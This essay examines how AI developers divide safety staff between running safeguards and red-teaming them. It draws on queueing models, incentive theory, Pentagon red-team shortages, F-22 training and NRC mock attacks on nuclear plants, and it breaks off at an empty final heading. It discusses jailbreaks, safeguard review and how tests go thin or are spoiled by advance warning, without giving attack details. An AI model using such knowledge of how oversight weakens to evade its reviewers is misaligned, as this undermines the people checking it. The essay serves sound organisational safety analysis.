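# Dividing AI safety staff between protecting deployments and challenging them

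## What are the two jobs, and why do the same people end up doing both?

Safety staff at companies that develop large AI models do two kinds of work. Protective work means running and repairing the safeguards of a system already in use. It includes filtering out dangerous requests, monitoring traffic, preparing the measures a new product needs before launch, and responding when something goes wrong. Challenge work means trying to show that a system or its safeguards are unsafe, by attacking them, reviewing the argument that they are adequate, or contesting a release. A person, team or manager responsible for both kinds of work has a dual role. Banks, auditors and military cyber units have had dual roles for much longer than AI developers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

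### One week with ten people

A hypothetical developer has ten safety staff. Four engineers build and train the misuse filters, three investigators look into suspicious accounts and study attackers, two people specialise in attacking models, and one is the head of safety. The company has a model in public use and plans to release its successor in six weeks. A product executive is responsible for the release date.

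The tasks in the table below are based on what real developers publish about their work, but the hours are invented. On the protective side, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes writing usage rules, running classifiers (smaller models that flag forbidden content as it appears), warning or banning users, and watching forums where attackers trade methods. On the challenge side, OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* lists demonstrations of worst-case behaviour, repeatable tests built from those demonstrations, stress tests of whole products, and research into why safeguards break.

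| Task in the week | Job | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filter against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) | Protective | 80 |
| Review flagged accounts; warn or ban their owners | Protective | 70 |
| Look for misuse spread over many accounts; follow attackers' forums | Protective | 60 |
| Stay on call and investigate one incident | Protective | 40 |
| Adapt filters and monitoring to the successor | Protective | 90 |
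| Attack the successor with its new filters in place | Challenge | 80 |
| Build worst-case demonstrations and turn them into tests | Challenge | 50 |
| Check the draft safety argument against the data | Challenge | 30 |
| Write the case for or against releasing on the planned date | Challenge | 20 |

The protective tasks take 340 hours and the challenge tasks take 180. Ten people working forty hours each can cover 400, so the company is 120 hours short, the equivalent of three full-time people. The two attack specialists can cover only 80 of the 180 hours of challenge work. The other 100 must come from people who build or run the safeguards, or that work won't get done this week. But the remaining eight people, including the head of safety, have only 320 hours for the 340 hours of protective work.

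Nobody at this company decided to create a dual role. It appears as soon as somebody tries to fill in the rota.

### Red, blue and purple teams

Computer security has separate names for attackers and defenders. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group authorised and organised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The blue team defends against it, and a neutral white team referees. But the entry also uses "blue team" for a group that examines a customer's network for weaknesses and recommends fixes when the customer needs an independent technical review.

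European financial regulation keeps the two sides further apart. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs simulated attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Under it, the blue team consists of the staff who defend those systems and do not know that a test is under way. Keeping the test secret from them is part of the measurement, because defenders who know about a test may depart from their normal procedures.

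In a purple exercise, the two sides work together openly. At the invented developer, an attack specialist would send prompts while a filter engineer watched the classifier's scores and adjusted it on the spot. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires a joint exercise within ten weeks of the end of the secret attack, in which the two teams review the weaknesses they found, the routes they never tried and the fixes they propose. During the secret phase, which lasts at least twelve weeks, the ECB allows limited joint work only as a last resort, for instance when the defenders have discovered the test and its secrecy can't be restored. The ECB values the joint exercise because people learn quickly from it, but does not accept it as a substitute for the secret attack.

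A purple exercise is also more limited than a dual role, because the two sides meet for a set purpose and then return to their own jobs. In a dual role, one person, team or manager stays responsible for both jobs.

### The three lines model

Red and blue describe who attacks and who defends during a test. To decide who checks whom the rest of the year, many companies use the three lines model, which divides up responsibility for managing risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the model and applies it to AI companies. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line supplies expertise to the first, and also monitors and challenges how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of the other two.

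The scheme spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so its popularity is the main thing in its favour. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for giving leading AI companies a third line, but warns that senior management can capture it.

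Safety staff are hard to place in this scheme because they do two kinds of work. They warn and object, so the product team sees them as a second line, but they also build and run safeguards, which are controls. Norman Marks, a writer on risk and auditing, raises the same difficulty about information security in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* He puts information security at least partly in the first line because it designs and operates controls, and observes that it also offers the monitoring and challenge that define the second. By that reasoning, the four filter engineers are first line for their filter, whatever they are for the product, and somebody else has to be their second line. The invented company has no third line.

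The Three Lines Model does not forbid a dual role. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which maintains the model, stated in its 2020 paper that the lines are roles that need not match departments, and that a team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. A new statement replaced that paper in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure remains and that the second line should be separate enough from the first to notice patterns and emerging risks.

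The IIA's 2020 paper is much stricter about the third line, saying that internal auditors should decline to give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run. It also acknowledges that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. Moving challenge work into a second line therefore separates the reviewer from the engineer more than from the executive who wants the release.

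### One person, one team or one manager

Dual roles come in three forms, and job advertisements include an example of each. These advertisements are better evidence of which duties a company wants to combine than of how staff spend their time.

The two jobs overlap most when one person does both. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) describes an engineer who builds classifiers to detect misuse and also researches automated red-teaming, meaning software that generates attacks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* likewise combines developing safeguards with designing the red-teaming that tests them. It is unclear from either advertisement whether the person hired would attack safeguards they had built themselves. At the invented developer, a filter engineer does this, training the filter on Monday and attacking it on Thursday. The engineer therefore judges their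 own work and decides privately how many hours to spend attacking it.

A team can instead hold both jobs and give them to different members. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes an attacker who works within the team responsible for the safeguards. The attacker doesn't have to grade their own work, but a serious finding means a weekend of repairs for a colleague who shares the same launch date, which makes it harder for the two to be candid with each other. If a filter fails, the team lead can also move the attacker onto repairs without asking anyone outside the team, which leaves less time for attacks.

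Putting the two jobs in separate teams under one manager takes much of that pressure off the staff but leaves it with the manager. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* describes a single leader directly responsible for capability evaluations and threat models, which assess how dangerous a model might be, and for mitigations, which make it safer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the post sits within OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation. A manager in this position is accountable for the safeguards one team builds and also receives the other team's reports that they do not work. The manager also sets the size of each team and has a say in which findings go further up. Even if the team testing the safeguards is frank, its report may be softened before it reaches the chief executive.

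These differences affect which remedies work. A rule forbidding the invented company's engineers to attack filters they trained would stop them from testing their own work, but it wouldn't stop a team lead from borrowing the attackers or a head of safety from rewriting the attackers' conclusions.

### The case for combining the jobs

Much of the reason the same people do both jobs is that few people are qualified. At the salaries in Anthropic's two advertisements, which run from $320,000 to $500,000, the three missing staff would cost the invented company roughly $1 million to $1.5 million a year. A recruit who arrived in the fourth week would also still know little about the safeguards by the sixth. But some of the reasons for combining the jobs would apply even to a company that could hire anyone it wanted.

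The two jobs require much the same skills. Anthropic looks for red-teaming experience in the engineers who build its classifiers, and it prefers red team engineers who have a background in preventing abuse and can devise new ways around detection systems. Knowing how filters fail helps people build better ones, and maintaining a filter teaches them where maintainers cut corners. Splitting ten people into two groups may also leave either the filter builders or the red team without expertise that only one person has, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

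Inside knowledge makes an attack better, too. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company recounts how it gave two government testing bodies, one American and one British, details of its safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. By Anthropic's account this let the testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly". The people who run a safeguard have all of this in their heads already. (The example cuts both ways. The testers were outsiders, so a company can evidently hand over the knowledge without handing over the job, although it took daily contact at critical times and frequent technical meetings to do so.)

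Combining the jobs also saves time, because a group that both finds and fixes a fault doesn't have to wait in another group's queue. If a launch is six weeks away and a report takes two weeks to pass between departments, a third of the time for fixing the fault is gone. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Tests showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and the company built new detection and enforcement measures before releasing it.

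In *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, Dale (2019) argues most forcefully for bringing attackers and defenders together. He writes that a red team that always gets in is failing at its real purpose, which is to make life harder for actual attackers, and that defenders who do not understand attackers have little chance of building defences that work. In one engagement he describes, defenders and attackers shared a screen and took ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm that would otherwise have taken hours. By comparing logs, they also traced crashes in a payment platform to a real vulnerability, which the organisation then fixed. This is one favourable anecdote in a paper sponsored by a security vendor, and it supports having the two groups talk to each other more than it supports merging them.

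The hardest argument to answer seems to be that separating the jobs can leave reviewers without the skill or information they need. Schuett collects past failures of the three lines model from the banking literature, including cases where the second line lacked the skill to challenge the first, or saw only what the first chose to show it without realising it. An independent reviewer who cannot find the flaw is of little use, and may do harm if the company takes the clean report as reassurance. A company with ten safety staff may have to choose between a reviewer who knows the filter too well and one who hardly knows it.

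Combining the jobs could still cause the invented company three problems. Urgent protective work may take up time needed for attacking the successor. People who built, ran or managed a safeguard may judge it more kindly than an outsider would. If the filter fails in the week of the release review, the product executive and the head of safety may give the same specialist different orders, with no agreed rule for whose order to follow.

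## Why does urgent protection push review aside?

In the busy week described above, the invented developer's ten people had 400 hours for 520 hours of work. Suppose the head of safety puts protective tasks first. Protective work then gets its full 340 hours, and challenge work gets the remaining 60 hours, though it needs 180. The company is short less than a quarter of the hours it needs, but challenge work loses two thirds of its time.

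Each decision to postpone a review is easy to defend. If attackers are using a new jailbreak today, everyone can see the harm in taking an hour longer to retrain the filter. Putting off a review of the successor until tomorrow does no visible harm, and tomorrow someone can make the same argument again. Putting urgent work first for a week would do little harm, but doing so all year causes trouble, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how much.

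### A queue with protection always first

We can treat the whole team as a single worker with two kinds of task, protective tasks and reviews, which arrive at random times. Without interruptions, a task of either kind would take the team one week on average. These times follow an exponential distribution, so nearly two thirds of tasks take less than the average and about one in twenty takes more than three times as long. Whenever a protective task arrives, the team drops any review it is working on. It resumes the review, with no progress lost, once no protective work is left.

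Let p be the share of the team's capacity that protective tasks need, and r the share that reviews need. If each task takes one week, p = 0.5 means one new protective task every two weeks on average, and r = 0.3 means three new reviews every ten weeks.

Reviews never hold up protective tasks in this queue, so r does not affect how long protective tasks take. On average, a protective task takes 1/(1−p) weeks from arrival to completion, and a review takes 1/((1−p)(1−p−r)) weeks.

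The formula for reviews follows from counting unfinished tasks. Because all tasks have the same distribution of lengths, the average number of unfinished tasks is (p+r)/(1−p−r), whatever order the team takes them in. Of these, p/(1−p) are protective and the rest are reviews. Dividing the number of unfinished reviews by the number that arrive each week gives the average time a review takes. At p = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the team has an average of four unfinished tasks, one protective and three reviews. A review therefore takes 3/0.3 = 10 weeks on average, compared with 2 weeks for a protective task.

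If protective work rises to p = 0.6, a protective task takes 2.5 weeks, half a week longer than before, and a review takes 25 weeks, 15 weeks longer than before. At p = 0.7, the two jobs together use all of the team's capacity. Protective tasks still take only 3.3 weeks, but review delay grows without limit. A manager who watched only the response times for protective work would see a moderate slowdown and might reasonably conclude that the team was coping.

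A single large incident has a similar effect. Suppose an incident adds four weeks of protective work for a team running at p = 0.5. Ordinary protective tasks still use half the team's capacity, so the extra work takes about eight weeks to clear, and nobody reviews anything during that time. By then 2.4 additional reviews are waiting. The team can clear only 0.2 of them a week while keeping up with new ones, so catching up takes another twelve weeks. At p = 0.6, the same incident takes ten weeks to clear and the reviews take thirty more, so review is back to normal forty weeks after the incident.

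### Splitting the team permanently

The company could instead give 65% of its capacity to protection and 35% to review, and forbid either group to help the other. Each group then has its own ordinary queue. A protective task takes 1/(0.65−p) weeks on average, and a review takes 1/(0.35−r) weeks. At r = 0.3, a review takes 20 weeks on average, regardless of how much protective work arrives.

| Share of capacity protection needs | One team: protective task | One team: review | Split team: protective task | Split team: review |
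|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 0.6 | 2.5 weeks | 25 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 0.7 | 3.3 weeks | No limit | No limit | 20 weeks |

At p = 0.5, splitting the team slows both jobs. The protective group is idle 23% of the time and the review group 14%, but neither can use its idle hours to shorten the other's queue. A pooled team wastes none of those hours. This is an argument for dual roles even if the two jobs need different skills, as long as people can do both.

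Reviews suffer in the pooled team because protective tasks always interrupt them. If the same team took tasks in the order they arrived, both kinds would take an average of 5 weeks at p = 0.5 and 10 weeks at p = 0.6, so reviews would finish much sooner than under either arrangement in the table. Few companies would accept a five-week average for protective tasks when they could have two. But pooling and priority are separate choices, and an organisation can reserve time for reviews to try to keep the pooled team while loosening the priority rule.

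Splitting the team protects reviews from delays when protective work rises. At p = 0.5, the split adds 4.7 weeks to every protective task and ten weeks to every review. Once protection needs more than about 58% of the team, reviews finish sooner under the split than in the pooled team. At p = 0.7, reviews still take 20 weeks, but the protective group falls behind by about one task every twenty weeks and never catches up.

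At that point the two jobs together need the whole team, so no way of dividing it can keep up with both. The company has to hire, turn work away or choose which job falls behind. Few executives seem likely to let a backlog of live attacks grow while reviewers keep to their own schedule. The reviewers will therefore keep their 35% only as long as someone is willing to refuse when the protective group asks to borrow them.

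### What the queue leaves out

The numbers depend on how much task lengths vary. If every task took exactly one week, reviews in the pooled team would take 6 weeks instead of 10 at p = 0.5, and just under 14 instead of 25 at p = 0.6. The limit would still be p = 0.7. So the general pattern, that review delays rise steeply as slack disappears, is more reliable than any figure in the table.

The queue also makes pooling look better than it would be in practice. It represents ten people as one worker, although only two of the ten at the invented developer specialise in attacking models. It also leaves out the time lost when a reviewer is interrupted. After three weeks on an incident, a reviewer has to reread their notes and may have to repeat some attacks because engineers have changed the model in the meantime.

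The model also holds p and r fixed, although each job changes the amount of work in the other. A review that finds a hole before attackers do prevents an incident later, so cutting reviews may raise p. In the short run, though, reviews add to protection work, because somebody has to repair each hole they find. Those repairs can wait in a queue too. A 2020 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended that one US military command rank the risks of unfixed vulnerabilities that red teams had reported. Better protection can also make reviews longer, because stronger safeguards take more time to attack. If each review took a third longer, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4, the average completion time at p = 0.5 would go from 10 weeks to about 23.

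Perhaps the queue's most important omission is that real reviews have deadlines. In the queue, a review waits as long as necessary and the team then completes it in full. The invented developer releases its successor in six weeks, even if a ten-week review is unfinished. A company in that position will probably test fewer attacks, skip the slow ones and write up what it has. In a real organisation, displaced review may therefore appear as thin reviews as well as late ones.

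### Incidents closed and flaws found

A well-known argument in economics suggests that staff's own choices, as well as their manager's, may push review aside. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides limited time and energy between several tasks while an employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. If the employer rewards the task that is easy to measure, the worker moves effort towards it and away from the rest. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

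Suppose one of the filter engineers has Thursdays free. They can spend each one closing four incidents or attacking the filter, with a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw. If their manager values a serious flaw as highly as forty closed incidents, which few managers would, the two choices earn the same credit on average. But after ten Thursdays, an engineer who chose incidents has closed forty, while one who attacked the filter has about a one-in-three chance of having found nothing. If they found nothing, the manager can't easily tell whether the filter is strong or the engineer was idle. Most people with a performance review coming up would choose the incidents.

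Increasing the reward for finding flaws may not solve this. It makes attacking more attractive, but it also encourages people to report trivial flaws or to report one weakness five times. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary and offer no bonus for the task that can be measured. They also conclude that an employer who puts the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a different job can reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. This is an argument against dual roles even at a company with plenty of staff.

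The argument fits challenge work less well than it first appears to, though. Once somebody has found a flaw, it is easy to verify because the attack either works or doesn't, and companies that pay outsiders for each flaw they report rely on this. Counts of closed incidents can overstate what protection work achieves, since an investigator who bans the same attacker's accounts ten times closes ten incidents without stopping the attacker. Companies can't measure well how hard someone searched when they found nothing, as when a report before a release lists no flaws.

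How strongly safety staff respond to such rewards also matters. Holmström and Milgrom allow for workers who put some effort into a task without a bonus, and a researcher who enjoys breaking models may need no encouragement. But if the incentive problem is serious, scheduling alone cannot fix it. Reserving an engineer's Thursday for review would keep the manager from reassigning that time, but the engineer could still spend it closing incidents.

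### Red team shortages at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has publicly described a shortage of challenge staff for years. Its office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and networks work under realistic conditions. For cyber assessments, DOT&E relies on NSA-certified red teams that belong to the armed services and defence agencies. These teams are already separate from the units that defend networks, so their experience is better evidence about how a separate review group fares than about dual roles.

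DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 reported that demand for red teams had more than doubled in seven years while many of the best operators left. The fiscal 2017 edition, covering a year in which DOT&E monitored cyber tests for 30 weapons and equipment programmes, reported that red teams could not fully meet demand and that a growing number of tests ran into conflicts and delays. Military cyber protection teams, which defend networks, had members who could play the attacker, but those members lacked the certification and skills to fill the gap.

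DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2018 reported that no red team was available for several assessments. The best teams were "overscheduled and overwhelmed by workload", and one Army team alone took part in more than 200 events that year. Teams also lacked the time and money to develop new tools. The effects showed a year later, when the fiscal 2019 edition reported that several certified teams had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them. No team could routinely imitate an advanced nation-state. The red teams' own training seems to have had an even lower priority than the assessments. The fiscal 2016 chapter had already warned that the pace of work left operators too little time to keep up with their adversaries.

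The office's explanations for the departures changed little over the years. In fiscal 2016 it cited higher wages and a more relaxed working environment in the private sector, and in fiscal 2018 better pay and less travel. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 added the chance to earn a high salary while working from home. In that report, DOT&E also attributed its worsening shortage of test staff partly to the new US Space Force's demand for teams of cyber defenders for all its missions, which comes closer to competition between protection and challenge. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 said that the red teams had lost many of their mid-level and most senior operators and that recovery would take many years.

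Separation does not protect a review group from this. In the split team described earlier, reviewers have 35% of the company's capacity and need 30%. If one reviewer in seven leaves and is not replaced, their capacity falls to 30%, which leaves no slack, and the review backlog grows without limit even though nobody has interrupted a review.

#### Steady numbers, weaker tests

A reader might not notice any shortage from the number of assessments alone. DOT&E's programme for military commands and services carried out 54 in fiscal 2018 and 38 in fiscal 2019, plus six long-running operations. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 gives 45, the fiscal 2022 report gives 49, and the events listed for fiscal 2023 add up to 50. The categories changed from year to year, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a collapse.

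The shortage shows much more clearly in the content of the assessments. Most of the equipment tests in fiscal 2019 used far weaker attacks than an advanced adversary would. In fiscal 2021 the office paid for "persistent" operations at six commands, in which red teams were supposed to stay inside a network for months as a patient attacker would. The office admitted that these were really "part-time" because there were too few planners and operators. This is roughly what one would expect if exercises have fixed dates and somebody counts the assessments, because an exercise that goes ahead with too few staff still counts, even if it is less thorough.

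According to the fiscal 2016 chapter, compliance with key security practices had improved steadily for several years, and most of the systems DOT&E assessed met the main criteria, but red teams kept breaking in. This shows that systems can do well on an easily measured result and still do badly on the one that matters, though it doesn't prove that anyone neglected harder work to score well on compliance.

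#### What went untested

Some important systems received little or no realistic testing in these years, but a shortage of people explains only part of it. The clearest case is the network that commands US nuclear forces. In both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, DOT&E said that a barrier to assessing the network was the lack of capacity to run operations and testing at the same time. Urgent protective work and review competed for the same resources, and the network could not stop operating for tests. DOT&E was paying for a virtual copy of some of the older systems so that red teams could attack the copy instead.

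Commercial cloud services that held classified military data went without independent assessment because the contracts did not allow it, so more red teams would not have helped. Most of the military's own offensive cyber tools also reached users without formal operational testing. According to the fiscal 2016 chapter, developers sometimes waived tests because they considered the time and money required unacceptable, although trials that DOT&E sponsored that year were quick and cheap and exposed serious problems.

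These gaps matter because the tests usually found flaws. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, cited an October 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office in which testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. If red teams had been able to attend the assessments they missed, they would probably have found real flaws there too.

DOT&E's account warrants caution. The office depends on red teams and asks for more money for them almost every year, so it has an interest in emphasising the shortage, and it doesn't publish a count of cancelled or weakened assessments. It has also reported steady improvement in network defences, and in fiscal 2022 red teams could make no progress at two or more command headquarters even after receiving access to the network. It gave these stronger defences as one reason red teams needed more time. Still,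 DOT&E has made the same complaint consistently for a decade. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025 again called for more red teams and trained test staff, and announced a study of the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce. It also suggested testing on digital copies of some cyber systems while the originals supported real operations.

### When challenge work displaces protection

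Protective tasks would be delayed instead if the pooled team reversed its rule and let reviews interrupt them. At p = 0.5, a protective task would take 7.1 weeks, compared with 2 weeks when protection comes first, and a review would take 1.4 weeks. At p = 0.6, a protective task would take more than 14 weeks.

The US Air Force has had this kind of problem with the F-22, a stealth fighter. It had only 186 of them when the Government Accountability Office examined the fleet in *Force Structure* (2018). F-22 pilots train to defeat enemy fighters, so somebody has to fly as the enemy. According to Air Force Times' *Homeland defense missions, organizational issues kneecap F-22s potential, GAO says* (2018), there were too few adversary aircraft, so F-22 pilots flew against each other.

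F-22 squadrons in Hawaii had to use their own aircraft as opponents in training, because no other fighters were based there. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that 55% of F-22 sorties in 2017 went to adversary training, though that figure may refer only to the Hawaii squadrons. Pilots playing the enemy flew their F-22s below full capability, and the Air Force rated these flights as useful only for maintaining basic flying proficiency. The flights were also expensive, because an F-22 cost $62,000 an hour to fly, compared with $19,000 for an F-16 and $9,000 for a T-38 trainer. GAO later reported that using F-22s as opponents left their pilots with fewer opportunities to train for missions in high-threat environments.

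F-22 units also stood alert to defend US airspace, and Air Force Times reported that this duty, like flying as the enemy, often took them away from their main mission. So urgent protective work and playing the adversary both cut into the same pilots' preparation for war. Pawlyk's *Air Force Missing Out on Opportunities to Employ F-22, Report Finds* (2018) lists options that would relieve them of some of each. They include finding other aircraft for alert duty and adding adversary support so that F-22 pilots could use their own flights for advanced training.

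This applies to an AI developer to the extent that attacking and defending use different skills. An F-22 pilot imitating a weaker aircraft practises little of what makes the F-22 useful. A filter engineer uses much the same skills in both jobs, so lending one to a review should weaken protection less. An investigator is closer to the pilot's position. After a month spent testing the successor, they may have lost track of the accounts they were following and missed new methods that attackers have started to trade.

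## Are people worse judges of defences they built or run?

Even if nobody interrupts the hypothetical developer's filter engineer on the Thursdays they spend attacking their own filter, the company may get a worse review than someone new to the filter would have produced in the same time.

Accountants call this danger the self-review threat. The international code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants defines it as the threat that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, whether their own or that of someone else at their firm, before relying on it for a new one. By that standard, having another engineer at the same company review the filter does not remove the threat.

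The definition leaves open why people's judgement suffers. There are at least four possible reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Four ways self-review can fail

An engineer who didn't think of requests in rare languages when training a filter probably won't think of them when attacking it. Honesty and bonuses don't fix this, because the engineer doesn't know that anything is missing. Colleagues with the same background may have the same blind spot, and so may an AI model that reviews models of its own kind.

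People can also see a flaw and be reluctant to call it one. An engineer testing their own defence might get an odd result, remember the good reasons for setting the threshold where it is, and decide that no real attacker would try this. The result is then left out of the report, even though nobody has lied.

People who had no part in building the filter can still have a career interest in a good result. For example, an attack specialist has a reason to stop searching early if their promotion depends on a head of safety who will earn a bonus for an on-time release.

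An unbiased tester may still spoil the test by telling colleagues about it in advance. If the tester mentions at lunch that Thursday's attacks will use ciphers, the investigators on duty will look out for them. The test then measures how well the safeguards work when staff are prepared.

A recusal rule would deal with the engineer's reluctance, but it wouldn't stop colleagues from talking at lunch. A separate reporting line reduces career pressure but doesn't remove blind spots.

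Insiders' knowledge of where a system is weak can outweigh all of this. Suppose the filter has ten serious weaknesses. An insider could find eight of them but, through reluctance, reports only six, while an outsider finds four and reports them all. The insider is still more useful here, and would be as long as they reported more than four. Which reviewer does better probably varies from system to system, so it has to be measured.

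### Paying people to argue opposite sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make an economic argument for separating the jobs that does not depend on anyone being biased. They explain, in terms of effort, why courts and other institutions give opposed causes to separate advocates when one neutral investigator could look into both sides.

In a simple example, the invented company will by default release the successor with its usual limits. It would postpone the release if it had strong evidence of danger, and release the model more widely if it had strong evidence of safety. If both kinds of evidence turn up, or neither does, the company keeps to the default. Searching for either kind takes a week and succeeds with probability x. The company can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can only base rewards on the final decision.

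Suppose each search has a probability x = 0.3 of succeeding, and one reviewer earns a bonus whenever the evidence changes the plan. Searching on one side changes the plan 30% of the time. Searching on both sides changes it 2x(1−x), or 42%, of the time, because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed. The second week of work therefore adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth about 8.3 weeks of effort to make that week worthwhile.

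If the company instead hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only when the decision goes their way, searching gives each a chance of x(1−x), or 21%, of earning it, so a bonus worth 4.8 weeks of effort is enough. The company gets two weeks of searching in both cases, but on average it pays the single reviewer the equivalent of 3.5 weeks and the two advocates 2 weeks in total. If x is one half or more, a second search doesn't raise the single reviewer's chance of earning the bonus, so no bonus will persuade them to look at both sides.

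These numbers depend on the company being unable to observe the search. In practice, it can read the logs of attempted attacks, and many salaried reviewers would look at both sides without a bonus. Advocates also have a reason to withhold evidence that hurts their case. If the filter team knows of a weakness but argues that the filter is adequate, the attack specialists have to find it themselves, with less knowledge of the filter.

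The scheme also needs a judge who belongs to neither side, so a head of safety who is responsible for the safeguards can't be the judge. The accountants' code treats advocacy as a threat to objectivity in its own right, which makes sense for an auditor who works without an opponent.

### Mock attackers at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used mock attacks to test security at commercial nuclear plants since 1982. In these force-on-force exercises, attackers try to reach and damage the equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them. From 1991 to 2001, the NRC chose the targets and the industry supplied the attackers. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, describes the attackers as a mix of police officers, guards from other plants and the tested plant's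 own guards.

GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) examined reports on 80 of these evaluations. It warned that the attackers were trained only in defending plants, and that some might want the guards to win. But the attackers won at least one exercise in 29 of the 80 evaluations, so they can't all have been letting their colleagues win.

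Advance warning seems to have distorted the results more. Plants had up to a year's notice, and in 45 evaluations they used it to train their guards further or to add guards, barriers or defensive positions. Of those plants, 22% lost at least one exercise, compared with 54% of the 35 that made no recorded preparations. Plants chose whether to prepare, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The records were also incomplete. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plant's security plan required, by an average of 80%. If so, at least seven of the plants with no recorded preparations also had extra guards, and the true effect of preparation was probably larger.

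The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 2001 and ran trial versions at 14 plants before redesigning them. In a letter defending the new programme, NRC (2004) wrote that the attackers in the trials appeared to do their best, but that some lacked the offensive tactics of a credible adversary. The regulator found that some attackers lacked skill, but it found no sign of misplaced loyalty. Guards who had spent their careers defending plants did not know how to attack one, which is close to a shared blind spot.

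#### Five options and a missing offer

In December 2003, NRC staff gave the commissioners five options for supplying better attackers:

- keep the existing arrangement;
- set standards and let each plant train its own attackers;
- set standards and let the industry as a whole train a pool of attackers;
- build a force from NRC staff or contractors;
- use people from other parts of the federal government.

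A force of NRC employees would have required 40 full-time recruits with a background in special operations or security, as well as equipment and training facilities. The staff did not believe they could have it ready by the commissioners' deadline of October 2004. They recommended the industry pool, mainly because attackers would return to their own plants after two or three years and teach the guards there what they had learned. The industry had wanted to keep control of its attackers. It also feared that a permanent force would become more capable than the threat that plants were required to withstand. The commissioners approved the pool, but told the staff to be ready to set up an NRC force if the pool failed.

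The staff's paper left out an offer from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear weapons sites and already had experience with such exercises. In June 2003 DOE had proposed to supply a trained attacking force. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the proposal was viable, could have met the deadline and should have been among the options. A staff member said he had told the commissioners in a briefing that DOE could do the job, though not that it had made a written offer. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of the proposal. The shortage of 40 people was real, but it ruled out independent attackers only if the NRC had to employ them itself.

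#### Wackenhut on both sides

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, received two bids to run the pool and chose the Wackenhut Corporation in June 2004. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, 30 out of 64 by the count of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO told the NRC that nobody would trust the results, whatever oversight the NRC provided.

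The choice surprised some NRC officials as well. The man who drafted the options had expected the testers to be on loan from across the industry, and had not considered that NEI might hire a security firm. Another official asked whether Wackenhut might attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively than those it guarded itself. A conflict of interest can make a tester too harsh as well as too lenient, and either bias would make comparisons between plants unreliable.

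The NRC's replies to critics relied partly on inside knowledge. Zimmerman (2004), who directed its security office, sent them a statement arguing that Wackenhut's familiarity with plant designs should make it a more capable adversary. NEI also made three commitments:

- The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, and no longer to the head of the division that supplied the guards.
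- The attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by competitors.
- No attacker would take part in an exercise at their home site.

The home-site rule did the most to address self-review, because it kept attackers from testing defences they staffed themselves. Recruiting from all sites reduced Wackenhut's influence, although about two thirds of the force still came from the company. Under the new reporting line, one manager no longer reported to the other, but both still worked for a chief executive whose company sold guarding and attacking. NEI could use its rosters to check that the rules on recruits and home sites were followed. It had to take the chief executive's word about the reporting line, although an NRC official visited the company and reviewed its organisation chart.

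The NRC's role in the exercises was probably a stronger protection than any of these promises. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and decided the result. Contractors followed the attackers throughout. Inspectors also knew how long guards should take to reach each position after an alarm, so an unexpectedly quick response might reveal that the guards knew what was coming.

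#### The inspector general's verdict

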